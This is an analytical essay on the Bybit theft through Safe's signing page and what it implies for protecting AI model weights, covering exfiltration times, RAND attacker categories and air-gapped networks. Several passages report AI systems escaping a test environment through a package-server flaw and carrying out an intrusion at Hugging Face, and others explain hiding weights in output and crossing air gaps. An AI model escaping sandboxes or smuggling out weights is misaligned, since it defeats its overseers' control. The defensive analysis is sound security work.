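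q × (c + (1 − c)p^k)

Adding even a co-signer that misses one fraud in ten would cut the illustrative risk from 2.1% to 0.21%, while adding three more executives would cut it only to 2.0%.

A co-signer protects a wallet only if the wallet cannot pay without its approval. Any two of Drift's five signers could approve a transaction, so an attacker could have ignored a co-signer that was just one of the five. *$285M Gone*, by the security company Blockaid, argues that Blockaid's own co-signer could have protected Drift, but Drift would have had to require the co-signer's approval for changes of administrator.

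Security researcher Taylor Monahan says that elaborate wallet services "make your attack surface LARGER, not smaller", according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. The Bybit theft is a good example, since Bybit adopted Safe's multisignature wallet for protection and the thieves got in through Safe.

Her objection applies fully to a service that holds enough keys to pay by itself, but much less to a co-signer with one key out of several. An attacker who took over such a co-signer could block payments, but he would still have to deceive the executives to make one. Bybit would be back at 2.1%, no worse off than before. If one supplier provides both the co-signer and the signing page, however, a single intrusion could both deceive the executives and take over the co-signer.

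A co-signer also has to check the transaction itself, whichever system sent it. The thieves who stole from Binance first used stolen employee credentials to access an internal signing service, which signed what they submitted. The people who can edit a co-signer's rules are another obvious target, so rule changes should have at least as long a waiting period as wallet changes.

For a wallet as simple as Bybit's, a list of approved recipients with a delay on every change would have given most of this protection with little inconvenience. A trading platform like Drift must handle many addresses and change its settings often, so it would find it harder to write rules that are both strict and usable.

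### What Bybit and Safe changed

Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), a June press release, describes nine security audits within a month of the theft and more than 50 new measures. It names three changes to the cold wallets. Security experts now supervise the whole approval process. Bybit has expanded its use of multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold a share of a key and sign together without assembling the key. It has also consolidated the hardware security modules that hold its keys.

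Two of these changes protect keys, but the thieves never had Bybit's keys. Machines that hold shares of a key will sign a false transaction, as three Ledger devices did, unless something checks it first. Chainflip's loss also shows that thieves can collect the shares when the machines run the same flawed software.

The supervision is more relevant, but its value depends on what the experts look at. If they decode each transaction on their own equipment, they reduce the chance of a shared fault. Watching the same screen as the executives only adds to the number of approvers, which makes a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the illustrative figures. The press release doesn't specify which they do, and it doesn't mention delays, recipient lists or spending caps, though some of the 50 measures may be of that kind.

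Safe rebuilt and reconfigured its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and restored its service in stages, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation. It also added the signature check and the signed release records. CryptoSlate reports that Safe promised to keep monitoring for outside threats, commission independent audits and use third-party services to identify malicious transactions.

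Rebuilding systems and issuing new credentials remove an intruder who is already inside, but the next intruder could still use a stolen session in the same way unless there is a limit on what one session can change.

### Who was to blame

Both companies defended the parts of their systems that had not failed. Bybit pointed to its intact infrastructure and said that it "is and remains 100% secure". In June it still attributed the theft to a compromised outside service and maintained that it had followed industry best practices. Safe pointed to its contracts and source code.

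No one has shown that Bybit's infrastructure or Safe's code was at fault. The thieves could succeed without such a fault because executives signed data they couldn't read and the storage accepted a file from one stolen session. Beyer points out that a normal audit of blockchain code does not cover how a company hosts its web pages or how its signers manage their keys, so a clean audit would not have shown that either was secure.

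Zhou was more candid with the New York Times than his company's statements were. heise online's *Biggest theft in history* relays his admission that Bybit should have moved away from Safe to a better system. According to Márquez, in *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*, Bybit's team had noticed compatibility problems between Safe and its own security systems three to four months before the theft. (Márquez also mistakes Safe's Rahul Rumalla for Bybit's finance chief, so the dates may not be reliable.)

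heise online concludes that those responsible at Bybit apparently knew how risky Safe was. Zhou's admission doesn't quite support that. A compatibility problem is a good reason to look for a replacement, but it doesn't show that he expected someone to alter the signing page. Nor has anyone published evidence that the incompatible security system would have caught the false transaction.

Bybit's harshest outside critic was Hasu, the strategy lead at Flashbots, an Ethereum research company. He told CryptoSlate that there was no excuse for failing to verify a message when moving over $1 billion, and that users should always assume a signing page is compromised. He argued that blaming Safe would teach the industry the wrong lesson. Mudit Gupta and Jameson Lopp focused instead on the power that Safe had left on one developer's machine.

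Changpeng Zhao also asked how Ledger's signing process had failed to prevent the theft, Blockworks reports. That question deserves more attention. Ledger's Charles Guillemet told the Times that such a thing was "completely unacceptable" in 2025, but Zhou had approved the transaction on a Ledger's unreadable screen. Guillemet had at least warned publicly about blind signing before the theft.

These critics mostly describe different failures. Safe was responsible for the bypass, because only Safe could have configured its storage to reject the file. Bybit was responsible for relying on a process in which one altered page could deceive all three approvers. Either company could have prevented the theft on its own, so stronger evidence against one does not make the other less responsible.

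Hasu is right that customers should check their own transactions, since Bybit could do that but had no way to check Safe's laptops. He goes too far if he means that Safe bears little of the blame. Safe provided the page so that users could read what they were signing, and most users had far fewer resources than Bybit to build a second check.

### Advice from companies with something to sell

Much of the public analysis comes from firms that sell ways to prevent such thefts. Ledger, Dfns and Blockaid sell signing products, while CertiK, BlockSec, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, where Rivas and colleagues work, sell security reviews. Their technical findings are mostly safe to use because anyone can compare them with the blockchain and the archived copies of Safe's page, but their claims about what would have prevented the theft are harder to check.

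Blockworks reviewed several of these claims within days. It dismissed OISY, a wallet that promised to eliminate browser extensions, because extensions played no part in the theft. It took Cubist and Fireblocks more seriously, whose products enforce rules such as pre-approved addresses. That assessment was right, because their rules would have applied to the transaction itself.

Blockworks also rejected a claim by Impossible Cloud Network, a storage company, that centralised cloud services were the root cause. It was right to reject the claim, but its reason, that the thieves had not hacked Bybit through AWS, was poor because they had changed a file in Safe's AWS storage. A better reason is that they used a valid stolen session, and one with the same permissions would have worked at any other storage provider.

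Some firms also claimed to have predicted the theft. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* says the company had warned in July 2024 of attackers misusing execTransaction, the function through which a Safe wallet carries out everything its signers approve. The warning was correct, but Bybit could learn little more from it than that thieves could misuse approved transactions, and it did not point to Safe's web page.

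A vendor can also give a sound warning without protecting its own customers. After the Bybit theft, the chief executive of Squads, which makes multisignature software for Solana, said that sophisticated hackers can "potentially compromise any frontend", according to Blockworks' *Solana multisig provider conducting ‘comprehensive review’ after Safe exploit*. Thirteen months later, Drift was using Squads with a threshold of two approvals and no delay before execution.

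## Which steps of the intrusion carry over to an AI developer

The Bybit theft had five steps: the attackers deceived a developer, stole a session, altered software, misled the approvers and irreversibly moved the funds. An AI company is vulnerable to the first two steps in much the same way as Safe was. How much the next two would help a thief depends on which people and systems can read the model weights. The last step differs most, because a thief has to copy a very large file out of the company, whereas the Bybit attackers only had to send a short message.

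### Running other people's code

Developers at AI companies run strangers' code every day. Most of it comes in packages, ready-made pieces of software that a developer's tools download from public collections such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages usually depend on other packages, which the tools also download. An attacker who gets malicious code into a popular package therefore doesn't have to deceive anyone at the target company.

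Malicious packages got into OpenAI twice in the spring of 2026. The first was a version of Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. Attackers had taken over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers, and security experts blame North Korean hackers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process on GitHub, rather than a person's laptop, downloaded and ran the malicious version of the package on 31 March. The process signed OpenAI's Mac applications so that Macs would recognise them as genuine, and it had access to the signing certificate. A thief with that certificate could have tried to pass off malware as an OpenAI app. OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not copied the certificate, partly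 because of when the code ran during the signing process, but replaced the certificate anyway.

OpenAI attributed the incident to its own configuration. The process identified a component by a label that can be moved to a new version at any time, instead of by an exact version, and it accepted new packages as soon as they appeared. A short waiting period gives other people time to find malicious packages.

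OpenAI sped up its rollout of such a waiting period after Axios, but had not finished six weeks later. On 11 May, a hacking group called TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings.

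According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware then got into some of the internal code repositories the two employees could open and copied a limited amount of credential material. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its Mac, iPhone and Windows apps. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended user sessions, replaced the credentials and found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen ones.

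The same malware, a worm that spread by itself, infected a developer's device at Mistral, a French AI company. Infected versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models were then available on npm and PyPI for about three hours. Mistral (2026) reported that the JavaScript versions could not run because they lacked a file, but that the Python version collected credentials from Linux machines that used it. As at Safe, the attackers went through a supplier's developer to reach the supplier's customers.

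Mistral's advisory rules out any impact on its "global infrastructure". But TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the company also confirmed that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, and that TeamPCP offered the stolen files for sale. Mistral said that the files did not come from its core code repositories and that the attackers had not reached its research and testing environments. The advisory and the confirmation are compatible if Mistral does not count the codebase management system as infrastructure.

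In July 2026 an intruder reached internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI then said that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and were responsible (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press, 2026).

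None of these companies reported a loss of secret weights. OpenAI didn't mention weights in its two statements on the packages, but it said in both that it had found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property, which would include them. Safe gave a similar assurance on the night of the Bybit theft and was wrong. OpenAI's assurances deserve more trust because it gave them after an investigation with an outside forensic firm. Their reliability still depends on whether OpenAI keeps records that would show somebody reading the weights.

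TeamPCP's worm stole any credentials it found, at many companies at once. The Bybit thieves compromised the workstation of a developer with unusually broad access and then stayed for sixteen days. A company that cleans up quickly after a worm could still miss an intruder like the Bybit thieves.

### From a session to the weights

TraderTraitor's tools would need little adaptation for use against an AI company. The group's credential-stealing program, which Elastic ran in its laboratory, copies saved logins for AWS, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. AI developers commonly train and run their models on services like these.

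How useful such a login is to a thief depends on what its owner is allowed to do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on this question, draws on the American research organisation's interviews with 32 experts. It lists five settings in which a company has to protect its weights: training, research on trained models, the company's own use of them, service to customers over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs. In each setting, some program has to read the whole file, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. RAND's experts gave a leading state's hackers a better than 80% chance of exploiting a less secure copy of sensitive data at an average technology company.

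If the developer's own account can read the weights file, as it might for a researcher who adapts trained models, the thief can start copying as soon as he has the session, without changing any software or deceiving any approver. A stolen session alone could not have moved Bybit's money, because transfers needed signatures from three executives' devices. An AI company with loose permissions would therefore be easier to rob than Bybit was, apart from the time the copying takes.

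A more careful company lets its staff use the model only through an interface that returns answers and never the file. RAND thinks this is practical because most work with a model doesn't require free access to all of its weights. Against such a company, the thief has to take over a program that does have access, such as one that loads the model onto servers or moves it between data centres. This is equivalent to altering Safe's signing page. One stolen session may be enough if developers can write directly to where that program is stored. If only a release process can write there, the thief has to get into that process. The Axios package ran inside one of OpenAI's release processes, although that one handled desktop apps and OpenAI has not suggested any connection to weights.

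Human approval also works differently at an AI developer. Bybit refilled its hot wallet rarely enough for three executives to approve each transfer, but programs load model weights whenever a server starts, which is far too often for a person to approve each time. A thief who controls one of those programs may therefore not need anyone's approval. The thief would have to deceive people only if the company required approval for a step the theft can't avoid, such as sending the file outside the company.

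A developer's laptop can be worth compromising even when no session on it leads to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 RAND report, examines the theft of the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. They are valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The TanStack malware got into OpenAI's source code repositories, where a thief would look for such methods, though OpenAI confirmed that only credentials were taken from them. An attacker who wanted these methods could stop at the second step of the Bybit path.

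### Coins and weights

A thief who reaches the weights faces a different problem from the one at Bybit.

| | Ether in Bybit's wallet | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the thief has to send | One short signed message | A file of a terabyte or more |
| How often the owner uses it | Every two or three weeks | All the time |
| What the owner has left | Nothing | The original file |
| Who can see the theft | Anyone, within seconds | Only someone who checks the company's own records |
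| What the thief can do with it | Spend it once | Run it and copy it without limit |

Some of these differences help the defender. RAND points out that the size of the file makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. The Bybit thieves needed their signed message to get through only once, and no limit on network traffic would have stopped it. A terabyte of weights takes time to send, and the transfer shows up in traffic records if the company keeps them and someone checks them.

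Constant use makes model weights easier to steal. Bybit could have kept its keys disconnected between transfers, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights loaded on machines that answer requests from the internet. RAND considers this need for availability a serious constraint on how far a company can isolate a model. Constant use also makes theft somewhat harder to notice, because programs on those machines routinely read the weights.

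The lack of a public ledger is probably the worst difference for the owner. Bybit noticed its ether was missing within about half an hour, but a model keeps answering customers as before after its weights are stolen. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks became known because copies appeared online. A government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them, so the number of known thefts is a poor guide to the total.

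Stolen cryptocurrency and stolen model weights are both hard to recover. Exchanges and token issuers could freeze or return a small part of Bybit's money, but nobody can do that with a file on a thief's own disk. The thief needs suitable machines to run a large model, but running it costs far less than training it. RAND quotes a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) processed by a stolen model.

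Stolen model weights lose value once the owner's rivals release something better, and most criminals would find them harder to sell than ether. Governments and competitors are therefore more likely than ordinary thieves to use the Bybit method to steal weights, though a group that steals for a government might be sent after either weights or ether.

### How long the copying takes

If a file has S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, copying it takes

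t = 8S / r

seconds, because a byte is eight bits. One terabyte is 10^12 bytes. At 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the company imposes an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave its network in a given time, and sets it at 5 megabits per second, the same terabyte takes about 18.5 days.

The attackers had access to Safe's cloud account for about 16 days. At 5 megabits per second, they could have copied 86% of a terabyte in that time.

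The round number is a little low for a large model of 2026. AI companies don't usually publish the size of their secret models, but releasing a model's weights reveals its size. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. The download, which appeared in July, is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

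| File | At 100 megabits per second | At 5 megabits per second | Speed needed to finish in 16 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One terabyte | 22 hours | 18.5 days | 5.8 megabits per second |
| Kimi K3 as released (1.56 terabytes) | 35 hours | 29 days | 9.0 megabits per second |
| Kimi K3 at 16 bits per parameter (5.6 terabytes) | 5.2 days | 104 days | 32 megabits per second |

The last row is hypothetical. Kimi K3's file averages about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot AI evidently stores most parameters in a compact form. Developers often use 16 bits per parameter during training, and at that precision a model of this size would fill 5.6 terabytes. A company that calculates its safety margin from the larger file may overestimate it, because a thief could take a compact copy made for the company's own servers or compress the larger file before sending it. The calculation should use the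 smallest copy that still works well.

With that file and a limit of 5 megabits per second, the thieves would have had a little over half of Kimi K3 after 16 days, and half a model is close to useless. But 16 days is only how long they needed at Safe. Nobody there had noticed them, and they left because they had finished. If they had needed 29 days to copy the whole model, they might well have gone unnoticed for that long. A limit therefore helps only if someone is likely to find the intruder during the time it adds.

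A limit also has to apply to all outbound traffic combined. If ten servers each have their own limit of 5 megabits per second, a thief with access to all ten can copy Kimi K3's weights in about three days.

The bigger weakness is that an administrator can raise the limit. Copying Kimi K3 takes three and a half hours at one gigabit per second and 21 minutes at ten. An intruder who acted like the Bybit thieves would spend weeks finding the account that controls the limit. He would then raise the limit, copy the file and restore the old setting, much as the hackers in Google Cloud's report did with a login requirement. The 18.5 days in the example therefore apply only to a thief who cannot get administrator rights. RAND's benchmark for its second-highest level of protection calls for hardware to enforce the limit, and a stolen session alone should not be enough to change it.

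### What grade of attacker it takes

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that AI companies and policy researchers use to classify attackers. The scale has five categories of operational capacity (OC), defined by the resources available to an operation. Each category has a matching security level (SL), at which a system can probably withstand operations of that category.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Matching level |
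| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations of leading states | 100 people in several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
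| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five categories unchanged in 2026. They renamed the levels for weights as WSL1 to WSL5 and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights.

The categories describe operations, and the same group can run both cheap and expensive ones. The Bybit theft belongs in OC3, judging by its publicly known methods. The public findings mention no zero-day, which is a software flaw still unknown to its maker. The fake stock simulator did contain a flaw, but the attackers supplied that program themselves. They then used a valid session, an ordinary upload to cloud storage and a documented feature of Safe's wallet. The theft took place only 19 days after they registered their web domain.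 One capable person might have managed some of this, but the whole operation required knowledge of Mac malware, cloud systems, web code and Ethereum contracts, which suggests a small professional team.

RAND's estimates support this placement. Its experts rated how likely one operation is to succeed with each technique against an average technology company with basic protection. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These are the scores for the techniques closest to those in the Bybit theft:

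| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceiving an employee | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking through services the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

An intruder who wants weights must at least deceive an employee and then gain further access. If these two steps were independent, an OC2 operation would have a 24% to 48% chance of getting through both, and an OC3 operation would have at least a 64% chance. The steps probably aren't independent, because a company that is weak at one is often weak at the next, so the chance of getting through both may be higher. A group that attacks five similar companies, with a 24% chance at each, has a 75% chance of getting through both steps at one or more of them.

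The 2026 follow-up rates the weakest attackers as more capable. Its 20 experts judged that deceiving employees, using exposed credentials and poisoning software packages were feasible even for amateurs (OC1). The 2024 experts had given amateurs at most a 20% chance of getting in through code that a company builds into its own. The comparison is rough, since the later panel was considering the theft of insights and answered yes or no to each question. But the TanStack attack is consistent with the later panel's judgment. A hacking group with no reported state backing got onto devices at two leading AI developers, apparently while targeting everyone who used the packages.

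The definitions of the security levels give another reason to place the Bybit path at SL3. SL2 keeps weights off employees' own devices and requires hardware keys for sensitive logins, but RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders. A thief who controls a developer's live session looks like an insider and has already passed the login, so the hardware key doesn't stop him. SL3 is the first level that addresses insider threats, and RAND explains that the same measures reduce the risk from attackers who pose as employees or take over their devices. SL3 also requires frequent comparison of systems with a known good configuration, which would have exposed the altered file at Safe.

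There is a good argument that OC3 underrates these attackers. They imitated the developer's habits for two weeks, tailored their code to one customer's wallet and removed it almost as soon as it had worked. Few of the many groups that can send a fake job offer could have done all this. Patience and careful targeting are capabilities, just as a stock of zero-days is. RAND acknowledges that its scores leave out the ability to combine techniques creatively. It also warns against judging state hackers by what an attack seems to cost, because they reuse their tools many times.

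The attackers may also have used an unreported zero-day during the twelve days of exploration, about which little is public. RAND's experts gave even OC3 operations a 60–80% chance of finding and exploiting a single zero-day, so this would matter less than it might seem.

The argument is right about TraderTraitor, which works for a government and could probably mount an OC4 operation. It is less convincing about this operation, because nothing publicly known about the theft required the capabilities that set OC4 apart in RAND's definition, such as intercepted communications, legal cover or teams for physical operations. Full implementation of SL3 would probably have stopped the theft as it was carried out. But the group could have tried harder against SL3, so an AI company that expects North Korea to target it should not plan to stop at that level.

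RAND's scale measures operations in people and months, so it may also need adjusting if AI systems can do more of the work. In 2024 RAND already marked the deception of employees as a technique that could change very rapidly. At Hugging Face, an AI system carried out an entire intrusion. If such systems can also do the slow work of studying a company's storage and imitating a developer's habits, a theft like this one will no longer require a team of ten, and attackers with an OC2 budget could attempt it.

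## What the theft implies for air-gapped model weights

An air gap would have stopped one step of the Bybit theft. The attackers used the Safe developer's stolen session from their own computer over the internet, which they couldn't have done if the machine they were logging in to had no network connection. How much an air gap protects model weights depends on what the company needs to do with them, because people use "air-gapped" for three different arrangements.

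### Three arrangements with one name

| Arrangement | What the company can do with the model | What has to cross the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline store for spare copies | Restore a lost or damaged copy | The file itself, rarely |
| Isolated training or research network | Train, study and adapt models, and let staff on the network use them | Software, data and hardware going in, results coming out |
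| Restricted service | Answer customers, or staff elsewhere | Questions going in and answers coming out, all the time |

Storing a copy of a model's weights offline protects a company against losing the model, for example if an intruder deletes the working copies, but does little to prevent theft. Moving ether into Bybit's cold wallet removed it from the hot wallet, but copying weights onto a drive in a safe leaves the originals on the company's servers, where a thief can take them. Offline storage does not prevent theft unless it holds the only copy, as it might for a model the company has finished and decided not to use.

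*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of rules for reaching the highest of RAND's five security levels, contains the most detailed plan for an isolated network. The network has no outside connections, but it can cover several data centres and offices joined by encrypted lines. Everyone who uses it has to sit in a shielded room without wireless devices. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance line can withstand an attack by a leading state. If none can, the sites could not be connected, and people would have to carry drives between them.

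A restricted service keeps the weights on closed-off servers that accept questions and return answers through a narrow channel. Only this arrangement can serve customers. It has a network connection, so it isn't air-gapped in the sense used here, though it is often called that. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, describe the innermost parts of their network, the "weight enclaves" that hold the models, as air-gapped subnetworks, even though these enclaves exchange code and answers with the rest of the network.

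The SL5 network has no public-facing parts, so nobody outside the company could use a model on it. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the most capable models to be worth more for a company's own research than for sale. A company that also wanted to sell access to the same model would need another copy outside the network, and a thief would target that copy.

### What crosses the gap

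The Bybit theft suggests an argument against relying on isolation:

1. An isolated system still takes in software, updates, data and instructions.
2. People prepare these on machines connected to the internet.
3. Attackers can take over such machines, as they took over the Safe developer's laptop.
4. Isolation therefore protects a system only as well as somebody checks what crosses the gap.

Any system in regular use takes in software or other material from outside, and the supply route can become a way in or out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report traces the escape to Artifactory, an internal server that supplies developers with software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the server and escaped through it. An outside thief could try to break into an isolated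 system through the same kind of server.

An offline store is nearly an exception, since it takes in little besides the finished weight file. A company could also update the software on a restricted service only twice a year. That would give attackers fewer chances to insert malicious code, but it would leave known flaws unrepaired for months.

The company can partly choose how much of the material comes from connected machines. At Safe, a developer reached the company's cloud account from the same laptop that ran a stranger's stock-market simulator. On the SL5 network, developers would work on machines inside the gap, so none would connect from a laptop like that one. The company would still depend on outsiders for packages, chips and much of its training data. Distrust designs its systems assuming that attackers already control at least one maintainer of the third-party code in use, which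 seems reasonable after the malicious versions of Axios and TanStack.

An attacker who takes over a connected machine doesn't always control what crosses the air gap. If several engineers compare reproducible builds, the attacker has to corrupt all their computers or something they share. They might share a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program a computer can run. A tampered compiler could put the same hidden code into every build, and the comparison would not detect it. Distrust therefore wants the compiler itself to be built step by step from source code that people can inspect.

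The conclusion is a little too strong. Even with poor checks, isolation prevents remote logins and limits what attackers can see. At Safe, the attackers explored a live account for twelve days and could try something else when a step failed. Attackers who send malicious software into an isolated network have to guess beforehand what it will find there, unless the software can report back. I would conclude more narrowly that isolation removes many routes of attack, and that the remaining routes are only as secure as the checks on them.

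Those checks work better for programs than for data. Weight enclaves would run only software that staff have tested and signed, the AI chips would verify the signatures, and nobody could write code interactively inside. Like the signatures at Bybit, a signature on software shows who approved it but not whether they understood it. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about approved operations that are harmless individually but could together extract the weights. One remedy they suggest is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. Today's chips don't meet the requirements that Thiergart and colleagues set. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor.

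Software would screen outside data in a separate staging area, and people would review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Data can do harm without looking like a program, as in the fake simulators that Elastic studied. Poisoned training data could also teach a model to misbehave.

An air-gapped training network cannot be verified as completely as an offline wallet. Distrust maintains that a signing system is safe from remote attack if people can build and verify every part of it offline. That is plausible for one small program on a laptop that receives a few lines of text at a time. A training network takes in far more code and data than anyone can verify to that standard, so its operators will always have to trust some of what crosses the gap.

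### The record of attacks on isolated networks

The most famous case is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 after it had damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It could spread on USB drives to computers without an internet connection. While the centrifuges ran at harmful speeds, the operators' screens displayed recorded readings from normal operation. Bybit's executives also saw false information on their screens. In both cases, the attackers only had to get instructions in and didn't need to get large amounts of data out.

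Spies also need a way to get data out of an air-gapped network. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious tools then known for attacking such networks, and all of them used USB drives to carry data. Researchers regularly demonstrate more exotic methods, such as sending data by sound or radio emissions, but ESET found no confirmed attack that had used one.

Attackers could operate most of the tools entirely remotely, while the rest needed someone on site. In the remote attacks, malware on a connected computer infected a USB drive when someone plugged it in, and that person then carried the drive across the gap. About half of the tools could only carry information out, so their operators had to decide in advance which files to take. That would hamper a spy who doesn't know which files he wants, but probably not someone stealing weights, since a file of a terabyte or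 more is easy to recognise.

All 17 toolkits attacked Windows, whereas AI companies mostly train their models on Linux machines, so a thief could not simply reuse them. I doubt this is much evidence about Linux's security, because the targets were presumably offices that used Windows. The count is also probably too low. ESET points out that security companies discover new attacks through reports from their products, and isolated machines don't send any. Several toolkits had been in use for years before anyone exposed them.

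TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal later stole sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, again with USB drives. An older case is closer to what happened at Safe. Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* describes how a group that spies on Japan and South Korea put malware on a secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company. The victims would have trusted that drive more than an ordinary one, much as Bybit trusted Safe's page.

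North Korea also has tools of this kind. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. APT37 is a North Korean group, but not the one that robbed Bybit. Its tools work roughly as follows.

1. Someone opens a malicious shortcut on a connected computer, which installs the malware.
2. When that person plugs in a USB drive, one tool hides the files on it and puts shortcuts with the same names in their place.
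3. The person takes the drive to an isolated computer and clicks on what looks like their own file. This infects the isolated computer.
4. Another tool leaves commands in a hidden folder on the drive. The malware on the isolated computer carries them out and puts the results in the same folder, for the trip back.

Park names no victim, so the campaign is evidence that North Korea is trying to cross air gaps, but not that it has succeeded. It still weakens any assumption that an air gap would make North Korean hackers give up.

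### Getting the file back out

The record supports the claim that attackers can get programs across an air gap, but it gives much less support to the claim that they could get a set of weights out. Spies usually want documents, which are tiny by comparison, and the Bybit thieves needed only one short signed message. Stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would mean getting 1.56 terabytes out. The size of the weights is the best objection to the argument from the Bybit theft, but its strength depends on how the thief gets the data out.

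A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. If it points inwards, software and training data can enter, but nothing can leave through it. Malicious software could still sabotage the training, as Stuxnet sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, but it could not send the weights out through that link. A research network also has to send out results, though, and an outward link that carries them could carry the weights too unless something limits the amount of data. The government guidelines on which the SL5 draft builds list one-way hardware as an option, but the draft itself relies on a two-way channel with a cap on how much data leaves.

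**Removable media.** A model's file size protects it least against theft by removable media. Ordinary portable drives hold two terabytes or more, so an insider who can plug one in could take Kimi K3 in a single visit. A distant attacker who relies on employees' own drives would need 32 trips if each drive had 50 gigabytes free. With 2 gigabytes free, the minimum that APT37's tool looks for before it infects a drive, the attacker would need 780. Blocking every drive that the company has not issued would therefore greatly hinder insiders and close the only route used by the attackers ESET described.

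The company's own drives are harder to secure. The SL5 draft requires anything too large for the capped channel to leave a weight enclave on an encrypted drive, which can hold a whole model. The people who approve the drive's removal see only the drive and a form describing its contents. If attackers have altered the program that fills the drive, the drive may contain something other than what the form describes, or the attackers may have a key that decrypts it. They would still need to get the drive or a copy of its contents.

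Encryption can also remove the protection that weights get from their large size. If a company keeps an encrypted backup of its weights in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can copy it at leisure and then needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long and too small for any realistic egress limit to stop. An encrypted copy is therefore only as isolated as its key. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the keys that the AI chips use in a part of the chip that the rest of the server can't read. This is sound, but a backup key needs the same care.

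**Egress limits and serving traffic.** An egress limit has to leave room for the system's legitimate output. Let L be the amount of data the limit allows out in a day, S the size of the file, and f the share of L that a thief can use without anyone noticing. The theft then takes

S / (f × L)

days. The table uses Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. The daily volumes are illustrative, and those for the two services assume that each user receives 5,000 tokens a day at about four bytes per token.

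| System | Daily limit | Thief uses all of it | Thief uses 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated research network | 1 gigabyte | 4.3 years | 427 years |
| Service with 1 million daily users | 20 gigabytes | 78 days | 21 years |
| Service with 100 million daily users | 2 terabytes | 19 hours | 78 days |

The objection is close to decisive for the research network, provided that nobody can raise the limit or take drives out. It is weak for a very popular service, because the answers sent each day add up to more than the whole model, and a limit that lets them through would let the model through too. The company running the service has to rely on inspecting what the traffic contains. A thief could disguise pieces of the weights as answers, so Thiergart and colleagues recommend looking for hidden data as well as counting bytes. Their design assumes that a model is much larger than the output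 it has to send, and they say that a company needs other controls if it isn't.

A large service can slow a thief down by dividing the work among many enclaves, each with its own limit. If 100 enclaves each served a million users, a thief inside one of them would again need 78 days to take the file. However, all the enclaves would probably run the same software, and a thief who had corrupted it could take a different piece of the file from each and finish in 19 hours. Bybit's three signers were defeated by the same kind of common-cause failure.

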